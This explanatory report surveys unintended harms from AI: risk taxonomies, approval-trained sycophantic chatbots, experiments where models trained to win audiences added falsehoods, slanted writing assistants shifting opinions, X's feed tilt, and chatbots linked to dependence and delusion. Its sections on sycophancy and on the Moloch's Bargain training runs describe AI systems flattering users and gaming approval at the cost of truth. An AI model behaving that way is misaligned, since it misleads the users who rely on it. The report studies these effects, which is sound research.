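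Only the first example in the table has happened. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and cut the value of the American stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell's tree is based on fault tree analysis, which engineers use to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. Every large-scale harm should therefore fit somewhere in the tree. Critch and Russell admit that covering every harm does not by itself make a taxonomy useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all too. They judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

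The tree is less clear about people who misuse a tool they did not make. For example, OpenAI created ChatGPT but did not intend the articles that the Iranian operators behind the invented journalists produced with it. Critch and Russell discuss repurposed tools under criminal weaponization, but their questions about creators do not lead directly to that category.

### One chatbot, three classes

Suppose developers train a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly, and it learns to agree with users because they like being agreed with. Which kind of risk this is depends on who releases the chatbot and what they know.

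If a small team puts an AI system online as a free experiment and millions of people unexpectedly adopt it, the harm is *bigger than expected*. In a fictional example from Critch and Russell, a chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month test, and its users almost never regret talking to it. After a free release, more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. When several friends hear this at once, leaving a job or college seems more normal, and whole groups leave together. The test missed this problem because its participants did not include groups of friends.

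A large company might instead release the chatbot to a billion people, expecting a major benefit. If it turns out to harm them, the outcome is *worse than expected*. In another of the stories, an email assistant gets more positive feedback when it makes users nervous about offending someone, so it learns to encourage secrecy and worry, although nobody designed it to. The makers later wish they had asked people how they felt about their email, as well as measuring how much they used the product.

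If the company's own researchers report that the chatbot is harming people, and managers leave it unchanged because ratings and revenue are rising, the class changes to *willful indifference*. In the story illustrating this class, employees raise concerns, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor then finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing because the company's automated testing system is too opaque to analyse.

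After the researchers' report, the harm would still be unintended, since the company is after revenue, but the company would expect it and could have prevented it. The chatbot could give the same answers before and after the report, so an investigator would need the company's internal records to tell which class applied.

Critch and Russell's third question is whether the creators expect a substantial risk, not whether they should. This gives companies an incentive not to study their users, since a company that never does so can stay in the milder class indefinitely. Lawyers would ask whether the company had been negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. In the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent harms between accidents and misuse. Identifying these harms would require another question in the tree, such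 as whether a reasonably careful company would have known about the risk.

### Three other ways to draw the line

In *The AI Risk Repository*, a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 documents. The repository sorts them by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. Among the risks that the researchers could sort, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest were unclear in the source documents. These percentages measure how often the documents describe each kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs.

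In their repository, Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Taken literally, this makes the chatbot's harm intentional as soon as the company expects it, even if nobody wants it. Critch and Russell put such harm in a separate class. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their causal categories are simplified, since many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks in the same way.

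The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without reference to intent. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) quote the full definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and able to spread widely through the products and services built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

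Because the definition includes the word "foreseeable", a company cannot avoid it just by failing to foresee what it reasonably could have. However, a less capable model with many users may fall outside the definition, since the risk has to come from high-impact capabilities. The Act's introductory text also lists deliberate misuse alongside unintended problems of control, so the legal term covers much more than unintended consequences. In finance, the same term means the collapse of a whole system through connected failures.

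The current International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices. The report notes that the EU uses the term differently. It puts manipulation under malicious use but also warns that current training methods may inadvertently reward models for manipulating users.

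For a chatbot trained to win approval, the four schemes give these results:

| Scheme | What decides the class | Company unaware of the harm | Company knows and carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell | What the creators expect and intend | Worse than expected | Willful indifference |
| Slattery and colleagues | Whether the outcome was expected | Unintentional | Intentional |
| EU AI Act | The model's capabilities and the scale of actual or foreseeable harm | Systemic risk, if the model and the harm qualify | The same |
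| Bengio and colleagues | How the harm arises | Manipulation under malicious use, dependence under systemic risks | The same |

Treating unintended consequences as a separate risk can help people identify the cause of a harm. Someone who reads only about malicious use would learn that a chatbot can manipulate people, but might look for a propagandist when the cause is how a company collects ratings of the chatbot's answers.

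### Harm without a bad actor

Unintended consequences are treated as a separate kind of risk because they would remain even if every bad actor were gone. OpenAI can ban the accounts behind a covert campaign, which forces the campaign to find another tool. Banning accounts would not change a chatbot that flatters ordinary users, because nobody is breaking a rule.

Competition can keep such a product in place even if its makers would prefer a better one. Suppose two companies share 100 million users. If both offer a candid chatbot, or both offer a flattering one, each has 50 million users. If only one offers a flattering chatbot, it has 60 million and its rival has 40 million. Each company therefore gains 10 million users by offering a flattering chatbot, whatever the other does. So both offer one, and neither has more users than if both had offered a candid chatbot.

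If someone who insists on candour took over one of the companies, it would lose a fifth of its users, falling to 40 million, and the other 60 million people would still get flattery. The change would do some good, but investors might soon want a different head. If a rule required candour from both companies, neither would lose users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe have this sort of coordinated change in mind when they call for shared norms and institutions.

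Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition makes people take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind to choosing unsafe development among paired participants in a simplified race. The participants came mainly from South Africa and Poland and were playing a game, so the result shows a human tendency rather than how AI companies behave. The Uber engineers' decision is a single real case of the same tendency.

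Many experts also see competition as a serious risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds in late 2025. The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 on a five-point scale. They estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations continued as they were. The researchers warn against reading these forecasts as measured frequencies.

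Harm can also come from many small choices that are each reasonable. Critch and Russell give the example of a chatbot that suggests a lunchtime walk in New York's Central Park. The walk is pleasant for one person, but if a million people take the advice on the same day, the park is unbearable. No single suggestion was bad, so checking answers one at a time would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a slight lean in political advice might matter when it is repeated in millions of answers, even though it is trivial in one.

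### Is the category too broad?

Almost any social change has structural causes, and nearly every product has some effect its makers did not intend. A category that includes nuclear instability, job losses and flattering chatbots gives regulators little idea of what to do.

Supporters concede part of this. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, accepts that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries and overlap with accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves offered a structural perspective to use alongside the accident and misuse perspectives, rather than a third category. An analyst using it can ask, for example, whether a product creates a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or makes a market look like a contest with only one winner.

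Dividing the category into specific risks also helps because experts can make a judgment about each one, even if their estimates turn out to be wrong. Slattery and colleagues list competitive dynamics, overreliance on AI and weak governance as separate risks, which call for different responses. Saeri and colleagues could then ask experts to compare them. The experts expected practical countermeasures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 10% or less, but expected five other risks to stay above that level.

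The objection is therefore a good reason not to write a law against "unintended consequences", but a weaker reason to ignore narrower problems that the label helps people notice.

### Does it excuse companies that foresee harm?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worried in the discussion mentioned above that if a harm is called "structural", a company can say that the market made it act as it did. To him, the word suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. "Accident" carries more blame when a company has released a product, and he notes that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

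Pressure from competitors helps explain why Uber's engineers turned off the emergency brake, but it need not excuse them or their managers. The engineers still chose to turn it off, and the managers still chose the incentives. In the chatbot example, each company would lose users by acting alone, which is a reason for a common rule. Either company could still tell users what it knows, or support such a rule.

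Critch and Russell answer the objection more directly, because their tree includes a class called willful indifference for companies that foresee harm and allow it. Learning about the harm therefore makes a company's position worse. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study did not excuse companies either. They judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing those risks. The researchers defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen.

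The worry is harder to answer when several companies share responsibility. If ten companies' chatbots together make people less willing to hear disagreement, each company can truthfully say that it caused only part of the change. Merton's immediacy of interest makes that argument attractive to all ten. Classifying the risk does not determine how much each company owes, so courts or legislators would have to decide.

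### Can anyone trace the effects to a cause?

Merton warned in 1936 that it is often hard to establish which consequences follow from an action. Uuk and colleagues found the same difficulty in research on AI. In the 86 papers they reviewed, systemic risks rarely had a single source and tended to build up gradually. If nobody can show that a chatbot caused a harm, critics may reasonably ask why anyone should regulate it.

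Some effects can be measured by comparing groups rather than individuals. Suppose a company randomly gives one million new users a chatbot trained to win their approval and another million a more candid version. Three months later, 23,000 people in the first group and 20,000 in the second say they depend on it and cannot cut down. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the approval training caused about 3,000 extra cases. Nobody can identify which of the 23,000 people would have been fine with the candid version, but the company can change the product without knowing that.

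Companies already compare versions of their products this way, usually to see which one people use more. They could measure harm with the same method, so effects are hard to trace partly because these companies control the products and their data.

The objection is much stronger for changes that spread beyond a product's users. If an email assistant makes its users more guarded, friends who receive their messages may become more guarded too. If those friends are in the comparison group, the experiment will understate the harm. Researchers can compare places that got a product at different times, but those places will differ in other ways. For a slow change in a whole country's trust or manners, there may be no good comparison.

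In such cases, acting before there is proof may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Critch and Russell point to food safety as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody could notice the effect of one meal. Regulators limit the lead without working out which meal harmed whom, and they could do so because scientists had already established that lead is poisonous. Researchers have yet to establish anything comparable for many of the suspected social effects of AI.

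## How can AI shift public opinion when nobody intends it?

AI can shift opinions by accident when developers train it to please users or win attention, when a writing assistant suggests some views more often than others, or when a feed shows people whatever keeps them scrolling. Experiments have found these effects on individuals, but many used chatbots that researchers had made unusually flattering or one-sided. The best evidence from a real product concerns X's feed, which moved some users' political views to the right in 2023. Nobody has yet shown that any of these processes changed the opinion of a whole country.

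### Training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly from training on people's ratings. For example, if a user writes that rent control always lowers rents, then in 55 of 100 comparisons raters might prefer a reply that agrees over one that mentions contrary evidence.

Even such a slight preference can produce a strong habit of agreeing, because the model gets the most approval by agreeing nearly every time rather than 55% of the time. Developers can offset this by also rewarding accuracy, but many political questions have no agreed answer for raters to check against.

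Sycophancy is common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how agreeable chatbots affect political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants rated, for example, their support for gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views left them with more extreme attitudes and greater certainty. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers warned that people's liking for such chatbots could create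 AI "echo chambers". However, standard models without the instruction had no effect on attitudes.

Agreement can also raise certainty without any flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, recruited 557 people for a version of a puzzle in which players try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. A player who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers going up by two". If they test 8, 10, 12, they learn that it fits the rule and become more confident, even if the real rule is just "rising numbers". Only a test that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can expose the mistake. A chatbot that keeps offering examples to fit the player's guess makes that test less likely. Similarly, someone who asks for evidence that immigration raises crime could receive ten accurate examples and become more certain of a claim that the full evidence doesn't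 support.

The broadest experiment, however, found that ordinary sycophantic advice brought people's decisions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

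Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less but did not drive them apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and a comparison with 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. These findings are some evidence against the fear that competition will push companies towards ever more flattery, although current models may already flatter users about as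 much as users like.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, or a more candid one. The Decoder reports that those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away more convinced they were in the right. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. An ordinary chatbot could therefore improve on a person's unaided judgment and still do worse than a candid one would.

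The direction of AI's effect on public opinion matters as well as its size. If a chatbot makes supporters and opponents of a policy equally more certain of their views, average support stays the same but compromise becomes harder. A poll that recorded only whether people were for or against the policy would miss the change. Nobody has looked for such a change across a population, and short experiments are not a reliable way to predict the effects of years of use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but they studied close relationships, not politics.

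### Competing for an audience

A campaign might have a model write two versions of every post and train it on the versions voters prefer. If voters can't check the details, they may prefer a version with an invented detail because it is more vivid, and training will then make invented details more common. Nobody has told the model to lie, and a campaign that looks only at its results may never notice.

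*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this process with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models were told to be truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played all 20, using a different personal profile for each.

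The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages and, in the version of the method shown here, on the audience's reasons too. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on new subjects, and another AI model checked the messages for falsehoods.

| Task and model | Wins above an even split (percentage points) | Messages with falsehoods before training | After training |
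|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so competition does not always lead to more falsehoods.

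The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts. Those posts became almost three times as likely to contain a falsehood, but about 95% still contained none. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's. Llama's disinformation rose slightly more, by 26%, so the mismatch does not affect the conclusion.

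Some of the false details were not obviously persuasive. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, while the untrained model had given no number. This fits the British experiments on chatbots, in which prompts that led to more factual claims also tended to lower accuracy. Audiences may reward specific writing, and a model that writes more specifically has more chances to be wrong.

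Training also changed the tone of campaign statements. Before training, the model presented one candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and afterward as someone fighting the "radical progressive left". The share of statements with populist rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Even if such statements are true, thousands of them could make politics more hostile.

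The experiment's main weakness is its simulated audience. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. No real voters or social media users took part. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary language models playing listeners did not change their stated beliefs the way people do, and that the choice of simulated listener affected which AI persuader seemed best. The 2026 findings apply only indirectly, because they come from conversations, while El and Zou's simulated audience chose between two messages. Still, the trained models may have learned what appeals to GPT-4o mini as much as what appeals to people.

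The experiment shows that training a model for popularity can make it less truthful, but it provides no evidence about public opinion. To get that evidence, researchers would have to train models on real people's choices and then measure what readers of the winning messages came to believe.

### Assistants that suggest an opinion

If AI suggestions for finishing a sentence favour one political side, the writer keeps seeing that side's arguments while deciding what to say. The writer may not think of the AI as a source of political influence. The developer may not have chosen the slant either, since a model can pick it up from its training text or from the people who rate its responses.

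*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that an AI writing assistant can affect people's opinions on a public issue as well as their writing. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the model instructions, hidden from the writers, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested how the text might continue, and the writer could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it.

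People who received favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

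Haste does not fully explain the result, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the assistant affected even those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. Few participants noticed the slant, with 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant saying its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

New arguments may explain part of the effect, but the influence appeared from the first sentence and did not grow as arguments accumulated. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may also infer what they think from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another possible process. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they considered. Someone with mixed feelings about social media could accept five true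 points in its favour and never consider the five points against it that they also believed.

A later study repeated the finding on more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions, including those who accepted none, moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the position those suggestions supported. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The information scientist Mor Naaman worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

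The half-point shift in the writing experiments is about ten times the effect that eight weeks of covert asides had on attitudes to a universal basic income, although both assistants hid their purpose. The most likely reason for the difference is that everyone in the writing experiments had to think about the chosen subject and give an opinion on it, whereas most conversations in the eight-week trial had nothing to do with basic income. The writing experiments also measured opinions minutes later, so they don't show how long the change lasted.

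The assistants in both writing studies were much more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models for slant without such instructions, using about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, the writing of every model tested was closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. This shows a common slant in what the models write, but not that it has changed their users' views.

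Naaman told Science News that changing an election's outcome would take only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". For AI to do this, many voters would have to use a slanted assistant to write about a relevant subject and then vote differently because of it. Nobody has tested this on people's own assistants or measured their votes.

### Writing and opinions that grow more alike

When millions of people use the same few models, their writing may become more similar even if the models favour neither side. The evidence for this is strong. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies, including one in which access to AI ideas made individual stories better but more alike. Another study it cites, of 880,000 texts, found that AI made them more similar in style but left their core content the same.

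Readers judge people's opinions by their writing, though more similar writing doesn't necessarily mean more similar opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit until it reflected their view. Other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

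When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. AI raised hesitant writers' apparent confidence by about 18 points and already confident writers' by less than 3, which narrowed the gap between them. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they left the AI version unedited 77% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. A warning about the distortion made no reliable difference.

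The distortion also affected readers. AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones did, and by 2.9 points more where the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Where the AI had changed this only a little, its paragraphs were not clearly more persuasive than human ones. The researchers cut the exaggeration by more than half by generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's own position. But writers then preferred the AI version less often (49% of the time, down from 59%), so a company that follows its users' preferences has little reason to adopt this method.

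In a different experiment, AI made writers seem less opinionated. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*). Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than in the control group. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so some of this difference may come from differences between heavy users and everyone else. Heavy users also said the essay was less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with it.

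The results probably differ because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, which it then expressed more forcefully. In the other experiment, people could let the chatbot answer the question for them, and a general-purpose chatbot often answers an open question by presenting both sides. In both experiments, the writing became more alike. When Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, the models moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

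These experiments show that AI can change what people appear to think. If a legislator receives 1,000 AI-assisted letters, the letters may sound more certain and more united than the people who sent them, even though every sender is real. The closest evidence on actual opinions is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. That could reflect a loss of variety or just better information. No survey has yet linked AI use to a narrower range of opinion in a population.

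### Feeds that rank by engagement

AI systems that rank posts influenced what people read long before chatbots. A feed algorithm typically predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, then puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. The company may only want to keep people on the platform, but if the posts that hold attention lean towards one side, the feed will lean that way too.

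Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because 76% had started on the algorithmic feed and the rest on the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on or off.

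| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Having a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Switching off had no effect distinguishable from zero. Switching on moved an overall measure of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, mostly among Republicans and independents. It did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

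The researchers also found that conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations were 58% less likely to appear. People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so much of the content the algorithm had led them to may have stayed in their feeds.

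This helps explain an influential earlier result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Users became less engaged and saw considerably different political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, but the experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no clear effect on X either. On X, three times as many users could have the algorithm switched off as could have it switched on, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing effect.

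The Meta result is therefore good evidence that a few months without the algorithm won't undo any effects it has had, but weak evidence that it had none. The X experiment doesn't settle whether Facebook's algorithm had an effect, because the platforms differ and nobody has published a comparable test of switching Meta's algorithm on. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were also slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than other users. Adjusting for these differences did not change the findings, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still make people who chose that feed respond differently.

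Other research on X suggests that the order of posts matters even within an algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party.

It is unclear whether anyone intended X's tilt. The experiment began after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, under different owners. Ranking for engagement could produce such a tilt without any political aim, but so could an owner's preferences, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If managers learn of the tilt and keep it, the case is closer to the willful indifference that Critch and Russell describe.

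Of the evidence on unintended influence, this comes closest to showing an effect on public opinion, because real users saw a real product for weeks. The size of the national effect depends on how many people use the platform. If a fifth of a country's adults were active on X and the algorithm moved five in every 100 of them to a particular view, the share of all adults holding that view would rise by one percentage point. Most users were already on the algorithmic feed, so some of that change may have happened years ago, and there is no version of the country without the algorithm for comparison.

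### Plain mistakes about voting

AI can also affect an election by getting facts wrong. Kevin Greene, who leads a project on digital conflict at Princeton University, checked the accuracy of chatbot answers and AI search summaries about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that most kinds of answer were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Some models refused to answer, and whether Google showed an AI summary depended partly on the language of the question.

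A voter may need several answers, and the chance that all of them are right is lower than the chance that any one is. If someone asks four questions and each answer has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). At 92%, it is about 72%. The real figures could be higher or lower, because mistakes probably cluster on difficult questions.

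A wrong polling date could keep someone from voting without changing their opinion of any candidate. If the mistakes affected all voters equally, they might have little effect on who won. Lower accuracy in Spanish makes an equal effect less likely, since voters who rely on Spanish would receive more wrong answers. The audit measured only the answers, so it does not show how many people acted on a mistake or how many checked with an election office first.

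## What other effects on society has AI had that nobody intended?

An AI tutor lowered students' grades at an American university, a leading computer science conference received twice its usual number of papers, and a hobbyist programming site closed its public index after AI disrupted its community. Some chatbot users have also become emotionally dependent or delusional, though it is much less clear how often chatbots caused this.

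The evidence for these effects has three levels. An effect is *observed* if someone has documented it, *associated* with AI if it is more common where people use AI, and *shown to be caused* by AI if a fair comparison, usually a randomised one, rules out other explanations. Only the effects on learning have been shown to be caused by AI in ordinary use.

### Dependence and delusion among chatbot users

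In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was roughly 560,000 people and the other two were roughly 1.2 million each.

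These numbers don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so 800 million typical people would include more than 2.6 million with schizophrenia alone, whether or not they used a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measures them could change the estimates considerably.

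In an Anthropic study of a related problem, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs or decisions. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a far-fetched theory. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, so a company that relied on ratings could miss the problem.

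Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the clinical records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening their delusions. The true number is probably higher, because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up. But the records seldom show whether the chatbot made a delusion worse or the patient talked to it about a delusion that was already growing.

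Experiments give better evidence on dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned voice or text and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned how flattering a chatbot was. People trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again, which shows how sycophancy could encourage dependence, though willingness to return after one conversation is much weaker than being unable to stop.

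### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate cases under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Iowa accuses ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

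OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, mostly for learning or practical tasks. A low average can still include a small number of very heavy users, whom the lawsuits are mainly about.

Private plaintiffs had already filed seven lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions, including some with no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025). A document from the Iowa Attorney General makes a similar claim and lists hospital admissions for psychosis among the reported harms. If people who had been well became delusional only after long conversations with a chatbot, that would weaken the argument that chatbots merely attract people who are already ill. But even these cases need investigation, because psychosis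 often begins in people with no psychiatric record.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, PBS reported. If the accusation is proven, this would be a case of what Critch and Russell call willful indifference.

These are allegations, and even a victory for the states might not answer the scientific question. In a consumer protection case, a state can often win by showing that a company misled the public about a product's safety, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The cases could also end in a settlement. Levy notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settle claims from nearly every state.

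Some people rely on chatbots emotionally, and researchers have found that heavy use is associated with loneliness. Doctors have also observed delusions that involve chatbots, but nobody has shown how many of these delusions a chatbot caused.

### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A committee of volunteers chooses which of the submitted papers researchers will present. The conference received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its public list has 1,665.

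The increase was even larger than the organisers feared. When they explained the new rules, they had predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions to STOC, because AI now lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Two other theory conferences had just grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and ICLR, a machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000.

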